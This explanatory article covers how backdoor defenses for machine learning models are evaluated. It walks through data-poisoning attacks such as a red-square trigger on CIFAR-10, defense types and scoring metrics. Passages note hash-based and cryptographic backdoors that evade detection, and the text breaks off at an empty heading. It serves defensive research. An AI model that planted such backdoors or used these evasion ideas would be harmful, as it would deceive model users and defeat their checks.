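# How Backdoor Defenses Are Evaluated

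## Backdoors, defenses and what a defense claims

A backdoor is hidden behavior that someone plants in a machine learning model and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. For example, a road-sign classifier with a backdoor might classify ordinary stop signs correctly but mistake a stop sign with a certain sticker on it for a speed limit sign. Some papers call backdoors "trojans".

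Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built that sign classifier in *BadNets*, which introduced the field's first attack. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the model labeled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On test images, each of the three triggers they tried made the model label more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on unaltered signs stayed within three points of an honestly trained model's, so an owner who checked only accuracy would not notice the backdoor.

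Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) collected 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025 for *SoK*, a survey of how researchers evaluate these defenses. Nearly all the papers came from nine leading security and AI conferences. Across these papers, researchers typically plant backdoors in their own models, apply the defense, and measure how much of the backdoor and of the model's ordinary ability remains.

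### One attack on an image classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset with 50,000 training photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as dog, ship and truck. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) use it to create one of the simplest backdoors. They pick 500 of the training photographs (1%) at random, put a small red square on each, and change the label to "airplane" (class 0). The other 49,500 are unchanged.

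Someone then trains a classifier on the whole collection in the usual way. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers agree with the labels. In an untouched photograph, the content predicts the label. In a photograph of a horse with a red square and the label "airplane", the square predicts the label instead. The trained model learns both associations, so it classifies ordinary photographs normally but answers "airplane" when anyone adds the red square to a picture of a horse.

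In this example, the red square is the trigger and airplane is the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. The poisoning rate, M/N, is the share of training examples the attacker has altered, which is 1% here. Rates of 1% and 5% are the most common in the papers Abad and colleagues surveyed.

Khaddaj and colleagues also measured how the effect grows with the number of red-square photographs in the training data. They trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the poisoned collection. Models trained on more red-square photographs favored the planted label more strongly on such photographs, but their output on ordinary photographs did not change.

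The attacker's two aims can be put as conditions. Let S be the clean training set, S_C the part the attacker leaves alone, P the altered part, and τ the operation that adds the trigger and changes the label. Perf(A → B) is the average performance on B of a model trained on A. For a set S′ of inputs that matter to the attacker:

- **Effectiveness:** Perf(S_C ∪ P → τ(S′)) is large.
- **Imperceptibility:** Perf(S_C ∪ P → S′) ≈ Perf(S → S′).

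The first line counts agreement with the attacker's label because τ changes the label as well as the input. Evaluators usually report the first line as attack success rate and the second as clean accuracy.

The red-square attack is a dirty-label attack. About 450 of its 500 photographs have wrong labels (the rest were already airplanes), and a person who looked through them would notice. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the pictures but leaves the labels correct, typically by stamping the trigger only on images from the target class. This suits situations where the attacker supplies examples and somebody else labels them. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of malware classifiers, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and the label comes from antivirus signatures.

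Clean-label poisoning has less effect per altered photograph, because the model can get those labels right from the content alone. In the experiments of Khaddaj and colleagues, dirty-label attacks at a 1.5% poisoning rate cut accuracy on triggered photographs to 19.90% in one setup and 49.57% in another. A clean-label attack left accuracy at 75.58% at the same rate and 41.89% at a 5% rate. A clean-label attacker is also limited by the number of photographs in the target class. In CIFAR-100, each of the 100 classes makes up only 1% of the training set, so a reader needs to know whether a quoted rate is a share of the set or of the class.

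*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a software benchmark with 20 attacks and 32 defenses, separates attacks that only alter training data from attacks that also control the training process and can shape the trigger and the weights together. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls training. In their first scenario, a user sends a network design to an outside trainer and accepts the returned weights if accuracy on a private validation set reaches a threshold. The trainer may add examples, change the settings or write the weights by hand. In the second scenario, the user downloads a ready-made model and adapts it. To test this, they retrained the last layers of their backdoored US sign model on clean Swedish signs, and the resulting model scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

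### What a defense returns

The term "backdoor defense" covers tools that do quite different jobs. The most practical way to sort them is by what they give the user. The table summarizes the inputs and outputs that Wu and colleagues record for their 32 defenses, and adds the auxiliary models that NIST describes.

| What comes out | When it acts | What the defender needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
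| A filtered dataset | Before training | The suspect training data, often a few known-clean examples | Activation Clustering |
| A safely trained model | During training | The suspect data and control of training | ABL (Anti-Backdoor Learning) |
| A verdict on a model | After training | The weights, usually some clean examples, sometimes many auxiliary models | Neural Cleanse, MNTD |
| A repaired model | After training | The weights, usually a small clean dataset | Fine-tuning, pruning |
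| A rejected input | During use | The running model, often some clean examples | STRIP |

Activation Clustering groups the training examples by how a network responds to them internally and isolates the group that differs from the rest. Methods that work during training often run a similar search while the model learns. Neural Cleanse, a model detector, uses optimization to search for a pattern that reliably sends inputs to one class. MNTD trains a classifier that takes models as input, and NIST notes that this requires thousands of auxiliary "shadow" models. Fine-tuning continues training on clean examples in the hope that the backdoor fades, and pruning deletes the neurons that seem responsible for it. STRIP blends an incoming image with clean ones and treats a prediction that stays the same as a sign of a trigger.

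One tool may appear in more than one row. Neural Cleanse, for example, can flag a model and then repair it, but good detection results are not evidence that the repair works. Stage labels are also used inconsistently. Spectral Signatures removes suspicious training examples, yet Wu and colleagues list it as post-training and Abad and colleagues as in-training. A method's inputs and outputs are a safer guide than its label.

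Nearly 60% of the defenses in the survey by Abad and colleagues act after training, 33% act during it, and fewer than 5% act before. Post-training defenses suit a common situation, in which the defender has a finished model but not its training data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, explain that the US intelligence community's research program on backdoors concentrated on finished models because many organizations take models from vendors or open repositories and never see the training data. *MM-BD* (2022), which proposes a model detector, also assumes that the defender is a user with no access to the training set. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for language models, between a trainer who has the data and controls the training process and a recipient who has only the parameters.

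Other users have less access. A company that fine-tunes a closed model through a provider's online service can screen its own data but cannot inspect the model it gets back, so it cannot use weight-based repair, however well the method scores. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) notes that defenses built for different stages cannot be compared directly, though a user can deploy them together.

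### What every defense takes for granted

Access is only part of what a defense relies on. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that each one also assumes something about the backdoor or about the clean data, whether or not its authors write it down. They found four common assumptions, each with a way to fail:

- Poisoned examples look different from clean ones inside the network. An attacker who knows this can design examples that blend in.
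- The trigger has a certain form, such as being small. A larger trigger that still looks natural gets past.
- Poisoned examples do nothing to help the model on clean data. Some clean-label attacks break this.
- The clean data contain enough well-represented features to classify by. Defenses that rest on this can certify that no attack below a given size will succeed, but real datasets rarely satisfy it, and the certificates cover only small numbers of altered examples.

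Their argument starts from an experiment in which they pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and kept the correct label "cat". Models trained on the result leaned toward "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else, even though a person could find every training picture and its label plausible. They also report that a tennis ball works as a trigger for the class "tennis ball" in ordinary ImageNet models, with no attacker involved. They conclude that a planted trigger cannot be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without some assumption.

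This reasoning applies most strongly to methods that search training data, and it does not mean that defense is hopeless. Their own defense assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, and it does well against most of the attacks they tried. An evaluator should therefore include that assumption when stating what the defense claims.

### Writing a claim that a test can refute

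Claims like "Our method removes backdoors from image classifiers with negligible loss of accuracy" are common, but no experiment could prove them wrong. If the method fails on some backdoor, its developers can reply that they meant other backdoors, or a defender with more clean data.

A testable version states what the attacker can do, what the defender has, what should happen, and what it may cost. For the red-square attack it might run as follows (the numbers are illustrative):

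> The attacker can alter up to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and their labels, using one fixed patch of at most 3 by 3 pixels, but does not control training. The defender receives the trained weights and 2,500 clean images, and does not know the patch or the target class. After repair, each of ten separately trained models assigns the target label to fewer than 5% of patched images from other classes. Clean accuracy falls by no more than one percentage point, both in these models and in ten models with no backdoor. The repair takes under an hour on one graphics processor.

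A surviving backdoor in one model out of ten would refute this claim, as would a two-point loss of accuracy. For a model detector, the outcome would be the rates of correct detections and false alarms, and for an input filter it would be the same two rates measured over inputs.

A paper should state the defender's resources in exact numbers, because results depend on them. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, applied fine-pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning, to models that had no backdoor. The models lost 3.79 points of accuracy with 1% of the clean data and 0.28 points with all of it. A paper that reported only the 0.28-point loss would be describing a defender who has the entire clean training set and could simply train a new model. Testing on models with no backdoor also matters, because a user who repairs every downloaded model will mostly be repairing clean ones.

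*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), a benchmark for models that several organizations train jointly, recommends that evaluators report how much a defense depends on clean validation data, trusted reference samples, advance knowledge of the attack and tuning of its own settings. Authors most easily overlook the last two because the person running the experiment already knows the attack.

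Khaddaj and colleagues' defense filters the training set. Against a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10 at a 1.5% poisoning rate, it raised accuracy on triggered images from 19.90% to 85.06%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.64% to 85.05%. The researchers trained 100,000 models, each on half the data, then discarded the 10% of training images with the highest suspicion scores, which meant discarding 5,000 images to remove 750 poisoned ones. In one test with a 5% poisoning rate, they discarded 20% because there were more poisoned images to find. A defender in practice would not know how many there were. The results are good, but a fair statement of the claim has to list the 100,000 models and at least a rough idea of the poisoning rate among the things the defender needs.

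### Why the evidence is hard to get

Evaluators almost always test defenses against backdoors they planted themselves, because computing an attack success rate requires the trigger, which only the person who made the backdoor has. The owner of a suspect model therefore cannot compute this rate and has to rely on results from other people's models and triggers.

Those results cover the kinds of backdoor that the evaluator planted. If a repair works on a hundred models backdoored with small colored squares, that is good evidence that it works for small colored squares, but testing more squares would not show whether it works on the hat. In most fields a tester would sample real cases, but few exist here, so the evaluator has to guess what attackers will do. NIST lists three documented real-world poisoning incidents: Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, mass emailing intended to corrupt Gmail's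 spam filter, and doctored ransomware samples sent to the VirusTotal malware service. As NIST describes them, none involved a hidden trigger.

An attacker can read about a defense before choosing a trigger, because defenses appear in public papers, usually with code. Wu and colleagues describe the field as an arms race in which a new method built on some observation is soon followed by another that breaks it. Evaluators try to anticipate this with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense they face.

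Theory suggests that no set of planted backdoors could include every possible kind. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, but makes an error when any input is slightly changed using a secret key. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) constructs a trigger from a hash function, which spreads triggered inputs evenly over all possible inputs. These inputs don't form a cluster that a defense could detect, and a tester who sees only inputs and outputs may never encounter the trigger. Both are worst-case constructions, and an ordinary attacker may well use a simple trigger such as a colored square. A defense that stops only that trigger is still useful, provided its claim specifies the trigger.

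## Scoring a repaired model by attack success and clean accuracy

Evaluators judge a repaired model mainly by two percentages, its attack success rate and its clean accuracy. Papers differ in which images they count, which model they compare against and how much accuracy loss they accept, and these choices can change which defense looks best.

### The three rates

The classifier is f, the target class is t, and T is an operation that adds the trigger to an image. The test set D contains ordinary images x with correct labels y, and N contains the images in D whose correct label is not t. Vertical bars give the number of members in a set.

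- **Attack success rate:** ASR = |{x in N : f(T(x)) = t}| / |N|
- **Clean accuracy:** CA = |{x in D : f(x) = y}| / |D|
- **Robust accuracy:** R-Acc = |{x in N : f(T(x)) = y}| / |N|

For the red-square attack on CIFAR-10, D is the 10,000 test photographs and N is the 9,000 that do not show airplanes. With the square added to those 9,000, ASR is the share that the model labels "airplane" and R-Acc is the share it labels correctly.

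The attack success rate (ASR) has to exclude airplanes, the target class, because a model that labels an airplane with a red square "airplane" is correct. *Partial train and isolate, mitigate backdoor attack* (2024) removes target-class images "to avoid errors", and *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) excludes them in its formula. If an evaluator included them, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10% on CIFAR-10, and 50% on a task with two equally common classes.

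Some attacks have more than one target. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) uses a more general formula in which the attacker's label can depend on the input, so the images to leave out are those whose correct label already matches the attacker's. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, built a backdoor that can send an image to any of the 1,000 classes in a standard version of ImageNet. They computed a success rate for each target class and averaged them. With 2,000 altered training images, the average was 81.0%, the median was 98.0% and the minimum was 0%. The average alone does not show that the attack worked almost perfectly on most classes and failed on some.

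ASR and R-Acc cannot add up to more than 1. The model gives each image in N exactly one label, and the image counts toward ASR if that label is t and toward R-Acc if it is y. Since y is never t in this set, no image counts toward both. The sum falls short of 1 by the share of triggered images that get a label other than t or y. If N included the airplanes, each correctly labeled one would count twice and the sum could reach 1.1.

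R-Acc is worth reporting because a repaired model can give a triggered image a third label, neither the attacker's target nor the correct class. Suppose two repairs both bring ASR down to 5%. One model labels 90% of triggered images correctly, while the other labels 40% correctly and puts the remaining 55% in other wrong classes. The second model now rarely mistakes a stop sign with a sticker for a speed limit sign, but it may well mistake it for a yield sign.

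Wu and colleagues found that the shortfall grew with the number of classes across CIFAR-10 (10 classes), GTSRB (43 classes of German traffic signs), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200). They conclude that recovering the correct label is harder when there are more candidates. Lower accuracy may explain part of this, because their standard network, trained normally, classified only 57.81% of ordinary Tiny ImageNet images correctly and could hardly do better on triggered ones. But the same network was more accurate on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, so accuracy can't explain the whole trend. Whatever the cause, it makes more sense to compare R-Acc with the model's clean accuracy than with 100%.

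### What a clean model scores

A model with no backdoor may still have an attack success rate (ASR) above zero, so zero is not always the right target for a repair. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues planted backdoors directly in the weights of trained image classifiers and optimized a trigger to move images from one chosen class to another. They then ran the same triggered images through the original models, without the backdoors. Across 16 combinations of architecture, dataset and class pair, the original models' ASR ranged from 0% to 96%.

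In one blood-cell classifier, the clean model never gave triggered images the target label and the backdoored model did so 89% of the time, so the backdoor caused nearly all of the attack's success. In a CIFAR-10 classifier with automobile as the source and truck as the target, the rates were 91% for the clean model and 95% for the backdoored one. That trigger mostly worked as an adversarial example, a small change to an input that fools a model nobody has tampered with. A fixed colored square would probably succeed much less often on a clean model. If a clean CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 7% of images and spreads its errors evenly, it will assign fewer than 1% of images to any particular wrong class.

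A reader should judge a repair by how close it brings ASR to that of a clean model. In the automobile example, a perfect removal would lower ASR only from 95% to 91%. In a classifier of tissue images, Eggen and colleagues cut off extreme weights and ASR fell from 88% to 35%. Although 35% is still high, the clean model's ASR was 27%, so the repair removed most of what the backdoor had added. An evaluator can usually get this baseline easily by training a clean model with the same architecture, data and settings, and a results table should give it next to the ASR before and after repair.

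### Combining the rates into one number

A single score makes it easier to compare many defenses on many attacks. Wu and colleagues report two such scores, the defense effectiveness rate (DER), which comes from earlier work, and the robust improvement rate (RIR), which they introduced.

- DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔCA) + 1] / 2
- RIR = [max(0, −ΔR-Acc) − max(0, ΔCA) + 1] / 2

Each Δ is the value before repair minus the value after it, expressed as a fraction. So ΔASR is positive when the attack gets weaker, and −ΔR-Acc is positive when the repaired model gives more triggered images their correct label. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and an unmodified model scores 0.5. The max terms count any change in the unexpected direction as zero.

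Suppose a ten-class model starts with an ASR of 99% and a clean accuracy of 93%:

| Outcome | ASR after | CA after | Calculation | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99% | 93% | (0 − 0 + 1) / 2 | 0.50 |
| Mild repair | 5% | 92% | (0.94 − 0.01 + 1) / 2 | 0.965 |
| Aggressive repair | 1% | 78% | (0.98 − 0.15 + 1) / 2 | 0.915 |
| Wrecked model | 0% | 10% | (0.99 − 0.83 + 1) / 2 | 0.58 |

The mild repair has a higher DER than the aggressive one because DER weights a point of ASR and a point of accuracy equally. That weighting is a judgment about how much each matters, and an owner who expects attacks might reasonably prefer the aggressive repair. The DER in the last row is harder to defend, because it is higher than that of an unrepaired model even though the repaired model's 10% accuracy is no better than guessing.

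The wrecked model's score also depends on which class it happens to predict. If it labels everything "dog", its ASR is 0% and its DER is 0.58. If it labels everything "airplane", the target class, its ASR is 100% and its DER is about 0.09, although the model is equally useless in both cases.

RIR handles these cases better. An ASR of 99% leaves an R-Acc of at most 1% before repair. The model that always answers "dog" gets one triggered image in nine right, so its RIR is about 0.14, well below the 0.5 for no repair. RIR also gives different scores to the two repairs with equal ASR described above. If both lose one point of clean accuracy, the model with 90% robust accuracy has an RIR of 0.94 and the model with 40% has 0.69, while DER is 0.965 for both.

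A defense that destroys a model's clean accuracy gets an even higher DER when that accuracy was low to begin with. In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested eight defenses on poisoned training data. Against a simple patch attack on Tiny ImageNet, one of these defenses, DBR, reduced ASR from 97.95% in the undefended model to zero, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 37.80% to 0.70%. Random guessing among the 200 classes would give 0.5%. The DER still works out at 0.80, because the model had only 37 points of accuracy to lose.

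The maximum possible DER also depends on the starting ASR. In the same experiments, the WaNet attack reached an ASR of only 45.90% on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, so even a perfect defense could not get a DER above 0.73. DER values for strong and weak attacks are therefore not comparable. This problem rarely shows up in published tables because researchers mostly study attacks with a high ASR, as *Low-ASR Backdoors* points out. In the automobile example, too, a repair that restored the clean model exactly would have a DER of only 0.52, lower than that of the wrecked model in the table.

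The max terms can also hide harm, because a repair that strengthens the attack without lowering accuracy has a DER of exactly 0.5, the same as no repair. When Eggen and colleagues pruned backdoored networks, ASR rose from 96% to 100% in a blood-cell network and from 88% to 99% in a tissue classifier.

### Fidelity, the TrojAI score

TrojAI, the US intelligence community's program, used a different formula. Reese and colleagues describe how its mitigation rounds worked. NIST trained both clean and backdoored models and kept clean and triggered test data for each. It passed the models to the competing teams without saying which were which, sometimes with a few data samples. The teams returned repaired models, along with any input filters meant to run with them, and NIST ran everything on the test data. The main score was Fidelity:

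- Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

For large language models, the organizers replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question.

In the worked example, Fidelity is 0.94 for the mild repair, 0.83 for the aggressive one, 0.11 for the wrecked model and 0 for no repair. The ordering matches DER's, but the wrecked model is now near the bottom of the scale. The DBR result on Tiny ImageNet scores 0.80 under DER but 0.02 under Fidelity. Fidelity multiplies its two parts, so a model that has lost nearly all its accuracy scores near zero whatever happened to the backdoor. It also measures each part relative to its starting value, so a defense that fully removes a weak backdoor can still score 1. Like DER, it wrongly scores a ruined model slightly above an untouched one.

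On the leaderboard for a language-model round in late 2024, the entry with the lowest ASR (40.5%) ranked sixth of seven, with a Fidelity of 0.30. Its average MMLU score was 0.25, the score expected from guessing. The top entry had a Fidelity of 0.52 and kept an MMLU score of 0.58, but its ASR was still 66%, so the triggers worked about two times in three.

These Fidelity values do not follow from the averages printed next to them. With a remaining ASR of 66%, the first part of the formula is at most 0.34, so a score of 0.52 would require MMLU to have risen by half. The board presumably combines results across models in some other way, and the ASR and MMLU columns are safer to rely on.

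### The trade-off as a curve

Most repairs have a strength setting, such as the share of neurons to prune, and a stronger setting usually reduces accuracy more. One pair of ASR and CA values therefore describes a repair at only one setting.

*UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) plots clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) at different strengths of a simple defense against DFST, an attack that hides the backdoor in neurons the model also needs for ordinary images. Because triggers tend to produce unusually large outputs in some neurons, the defense caps each neuron's output at a fixed number of standard deviations above its average on clean images. The backdoored CIFAR-10 model started at 92.25% accuracy and 99.77% ASR. A cap at 3.5 standard deviations left about 90% accuracy and 20% ASR, and a cap at 1.5 left about 40% accuracy and 4% ASR.

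A paper could truthfully report that this defense reduces ASR to 4%, or that it lowers accuracy by only about two points, but those results come from different settings. UNIT, proposed by Cheng and colleagues, fits a separate cap for each neuron and reached 4.0% ASR at 91.6% accuracy. Compared with either setting of the simple defense, UNIT was better on at least one measure and no worse on the other, so it did better here however accuracy is weighed against ASR. When the curves of two defenses cross, the better choice depends on how much accuracy the owner is willing to give up.

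The shape of the curve also matters. Schneider and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they fine-tuned an ImageNet model containing their backdoor, ASR fell in proportion to the accuracy loss they allowed. Neural Cleanse was an exception because it reduces accuracy only slightly, so loosening the limit does little to lower ASR further. Their result covers one architecture and their own attack, and it does not seem to be a general rule. In the curve from Cheng and colleagues, ASR fell by about 80 points over the first two points or so of lost accuracy, and by only 16 more over the next 50.

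A defender can also use more clean data instead of giving up more accuracy. Fine-tuning on 1% of the clean training set lowered the ASR of the weakest version of Schneider and colleagues' attack from 80.1% to 70.3%. Removing that backdoor completely while losing no more than 2% of accuracy required about 40% of the set, or 512,466 images.

### Cutoffs, and how they change a ranking

Plotting full curves of attack success rate (ASR) against clean accuracy takes many runs, so evaluators often fix a limit on lost accuracy and report the ASR reached within it. Schneider and colleagues stopped any defense that lowered accuracy by more than 2%, and Cheng and colleagues allowed UNIT a 2% loss. Eggen and colleagues allowed 5% for pruning, for adding noise to the weights and for cutting off extreme weights. Pu and colleagues instead counted a defense as successful if ASR ended below 20%, with no condition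 on accuracy.

A limit on lost clean accuracy can determine the result by keeping a defense from changing the model much. Schneider and colleagues first used fine-pruning settings from earlier work, which removed 10% of the filters in a layer. The loss in clean accuracy exceeded their 2% limit, so they lowered the pruning rate to 0.1%. The attack success rate then fell by 6.6 points against the weakest version of their attack and by 0.1 points against the strongest. These results fairly describe what fine-pruning achieves within the limit, but they give little evidence about whether pruning can remove the backdoor at all.

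A success rule that ignores accuracy can pass a defense that badly damages the model. CLP, a pruning method, passes Pu and colleagues' test against an attack on Imagenette that blends a faint picture over the whole image. It cut ASR from 95.50% to 0%, but accuracy fell from 96.60% to 13.30%. Their own method also reached 0% ASR, with 73.13% accuracy. With a 5-point limit on accuracy loss, all eight defenses would have failed against all five attacks on this dataset, since the smallest loss was about 12 points.

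The 20% threshold also doesn't account for the clean model's own ASR. In Eggen and colleagues' experiments, that ASR was above 20% in 14 of the 16 combinations, so a defense that restored the clean model perfectly would have failed in all 14.

The main comparison in *UNIT* shows how a cutoff changes the ranking of defenses. Cheng and colleagues averaged the results of eight defenses over 14 attacks on CIFAR-10. Among these defenses, SEAM, NAD and I-BAU repair a model by further training, and ANP prunes neurons. Before repair, the models averaged 94.26% accuracy and a 98.39% attack success rate.

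| Defense | Accuracy lost (points) | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|
| UNIT | 2.49 | 3.20% |
| SEAM | 2.78 | 8.08% |
| NAD | 3.41 | 12.92% |
| Neural Cleanse | 2.90 | 18.80% |
| Fine-pruning | 4.59 | 20.22% |
| I-BAU | 4.24 | 24.36% |
| ANP | 3.25 | 27.31% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.69 | 28.37% |

With a 5-point limit on clean accuracy loss, all eight defenses qualify and NAD ranks third by attack success rate (ASR). With a 3-point limit, only UNIT, SEAM and Neural Cleanse qualify, so Neural Cleanse moves up to third although it left a higher ASR than NAD. With a 2-point limit, no defense qualifies, including UNIT, which had a 2-point budget. UNIT checks its budget on about 500 of the defender's clean images, where two points is ten images, so the loss on the full test set can easily be larger.

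Applying a limit to finished results like this is somewhat unfair, because NAD might have met the 3-point limit with gentler settings, though with a higher ASR. Tuning every defense to the same accuracy loss first gives a better comparison, but the result then depends on how carefully the evaluator tunes each one.

The averages in the table also hide large differences between attacks. Neural Cleanse passes the 20% rule with an average ASR of 18.80%. It left ASR below 5% against nine of the 14 attacks, but at 93.31% against Reflection and 97.88% against SIG. The repair would have done almost nothing for an owner whose model contained either of those two backdoors. UNIT's worst result was 15.03%, so its average is a better guide to what an individual owner could expect. Reporting the worst case next to the average makes these differences visible.

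Papers should also say what their percentage refers to. A loss of "2%" can mean two percentage points or 2% of the starting accuracy, which is less than one point for a model that starts at 38%. The loss depends on which model it is measured from, too. In one CIFAR-10 case, planting the backdoor had already reduced accuracy from 94% to 89%, and measuring from the backdoored model leaves out those five points.

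A low ASR within any of these limits describes the model immediately after repair. Determining whether the backdoor returns after further training requires a separate test.

### The cost of repairing a clean model

A clean model has no backdoor to remove, so a repair can only be judged by how much accuracy it loses. Cheng and colleagues measured this by applying UNIT to six clean models with different architectures and datasets. The loss ranged from 0.32 percentage points, for a small network on CIFAR-100, to 2.83 points, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They call this impact minimal, but the ResNet-18's error rate rose from 4.92% to 7.75%, which means it made over 50% more mistakes.

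Loss on backdoored models is a poor substitute for this test because it depends on how the backdoor changed the model as well as on the same strength setting. A report should give the amount of clean data the defender had alongside the result, as the fine-pruning tests by Xu and colleagues showed.

The combined scores do not help when the model being repaired is clean. A clean model has little or no ASR to remove, so its DER can barely rise above 0.5 even if the repair does little damage, and it falls below 0.5 as soon as accuracy drops. Fidelity is worse because it divides by the starting ASR, which may be zero. Clean accuracy before and after repair is the clearest measure to report.

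The TrojAI leaderboard listed the average MMLU score of repaired clean models in a separate column. The leading entry's clean models averaged 0.576, and its backdoored models averaged 0.579. Clean models repaired by the two lowest-ranked entries averaged 0.251 and 0.234, about the level of random guessing.

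## Scoring a detector by hits and false alarms

A detector leaves the model as it is and returns a verdict, so evaluators score it by counting right and wrong verdicts. What counts as one case depends on the task. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, their account of a competition between detectors, distinguish three levels of detection:

- **Judging a model.** Each model is one case. The evaluator has to train or obtain every one of them, so these tests are often small.
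- **Finding poisoned training examples.** Each example is one case. CIFAR-10 supplies 50,000 cases at once, but they all come from one dataset and one attack.
- **Flagging triggered inputs.** Each input to the running model is one case. Here, too, thousands of cases may come from a single backdoored model.

A "95% detection rate" therefore means something different in each task. A filter that finds 95% of the poisoned images in one dataset may find a very different share in a dataset poisoned another way.

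### Hit rate, false alarm rate and precision

The same three rates apply to all three tasks. For a model detector they are:

- **True positive rate (TPR)** = backdoored models flagged / all backdoored models
- **False positive rate (FPR)** = clean models flagged / all clean models
- **Precision** = backdoored models flagged / all models flagged

Some papers call the TPR "recall". Precision is the probability that a flagged model is backdoored, which is what a user wants to know after an alert. Precision depends on how common backdoors are.

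Suppose a repository holds 1,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors, and a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. It flags 9 of the backdoored models and about 50 of the 990 clean ones. Precision is 9/59, or about 15%, so a user who discards every flagged model throws away more than five clean models for each backdoored one. The FPR would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the flagged models to be backdoored.

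Test sets usually have a much higher share of backdoored models than this. Half of the networks in the detection track of Mazeika and colleagues' competition had a backdoor, and on such a set the same detector would have a precision of 95%. A paper that reports precision should state the share of backdoored cases, or readers cannot apply the figure to their own situation. Accuracy can also mislead when backdoors are rare. In the repository, a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99% of the models correctly, while the useful one would classify 95% correctly.

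Some tools also give a third verdict. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner for language models that labels some clean models "suspicious" and holds them for review. If an evaluator counts only "backdoored" verdicts as alarms, the FPR will not include these clean models as false positives, even though someone has to review them.

### Neural Cleanse and its fixed cutoff

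Most detectors compute a score for each case and flag the cases whose score passes a cutoff. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) used a cutoff of 2 for every model it tested.

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that sends nearly all clean images to that class. A backdoor gives the model a shortcut into the target class, so the patch for that class should be unusually small. The method measures a patch by its L1 norm, the sum of its mask's values over all pixels. It then computes an anomaly index for each class:

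- Anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a class as a backdoor target if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

For example, a ten-class model might have patch sizes of 20, 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100. The median is 77.5 and the MAD is 12.5, so the smallest patch has an index of 57.5/18.5, or 3.1, and the method flags its class. If a larger trigger had made the smallest patch 45, the index would be 1.75 and the model would pass.

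Wang and colleagues justify the cutoff by noting that, under a normal distribution, a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. That reasoning applies to a single class, but a model is judged by its most extreme class. If the sizes were normal and independent, about 2.3% of clean classes would be small enough to pass the cutoff. A clean ten-class model would then cause a false alarm about one time in five, and a clean model with 1,283 classes almost always would. In their tests, however, every clean model scored below 2, including one with 1,283 classes. The sizes evidently do not follow a normal distribution, so the FPR can only be measured by testing clean models, not inferred from the 95% figure.

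In those tests all six backdoored models scored above 3, so the cutoff separated them from all the clean ones. Neural Cleanse was less accurate at identifying individual classes. In the backdoored version of the 1,283-class face recognition model, it flagged the real target and 23 clean classes, which left 24 candidates for the attacker's target. Wang and colleagues do not consider the extra flags a problem, because those classes are more vulnerable than the others and their repair method can patch them too.

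The cutoff has not transferred well to other experiments. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that a cutoff of 2 sometimes leads to very high false positive rates. *PolicyCleanse* (2022), which looks for backdoors in reinforcement learning agents, uses the same kind of index with a cutoff of 4. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a clean CIFAR-10 model scored 1.32 and two backdoored ones scored 1.65 and 0.81, so Neural Cleanse flagged none of them. Lowering the cutoff to 1.5 would have caught the model at 1.65 without a false alarm, but no cutoff could have caught the one at 0.81 without also flagging the clean model.

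An evaluator can instead set the cutoff from clean cases, so that a chosen share of them would cause false alarms. The detector UNMASK takes this approach in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), and its FPR on unpoisoned models ranged from 5.2% to 7.6% across eight settings. This makes the false alarm rate fairly predictable, though the hit rate still depends on the attack.

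### The ROC curve and what its area hides

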